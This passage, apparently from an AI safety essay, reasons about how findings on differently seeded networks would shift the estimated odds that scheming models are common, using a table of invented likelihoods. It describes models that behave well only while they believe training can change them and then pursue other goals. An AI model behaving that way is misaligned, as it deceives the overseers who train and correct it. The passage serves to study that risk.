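Agreement would be more informative because it is less expected. Under the same assumptions, its probability is 0.1 if schemers are common and 0.2 if they are rare, so finding agreement would lower the 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

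Repeating the study wouldn't help much either. Ten independent findings of divergence would raise the probability to about 27 per cent, but ten studies of similar networks aren't independent. Once we know that networks of some kind tend to diverge, the next one is almost certain to diverge under either hypothesis.

A finding moves the probability further if it would be much more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. These figures are invented, but the differences between them seem roughly right:

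| Finding | Probability if schemers are common | Probability if schemers are rare | New probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds have different mechanisms and behave alike everywhere tested | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Seeds differ in accuracy out of distribution | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% |
| Equally able seeds pursue different long-term outcomes and find new routes to them | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% |
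| Several seeds behave well only while they believe that training can change them, and then pursue other goals | 0.3 | 0.01 | 77% |
| A hundred able seeds keep the intended goal in tests that reliably expose planted schemers | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1% |

The finding about long-term outcomes would change our view because it concerns goals, and scheming requires a long-term goal. But it would be compatible with none of the seeds deceiving anyone. Good behaviour that depends on a belief about being changed is much closer to what defines a schemer, although a fitness-seeker might show it too. Scheming would be the better explanation if the model were pursuing some further goal.

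The result in the last row would be the most reassuring, but only for that training procedure. Even if the tests never missed a schemer, finding none among 100 seeds would be compatible with a true rate of scheming of up to about 3 per cent.
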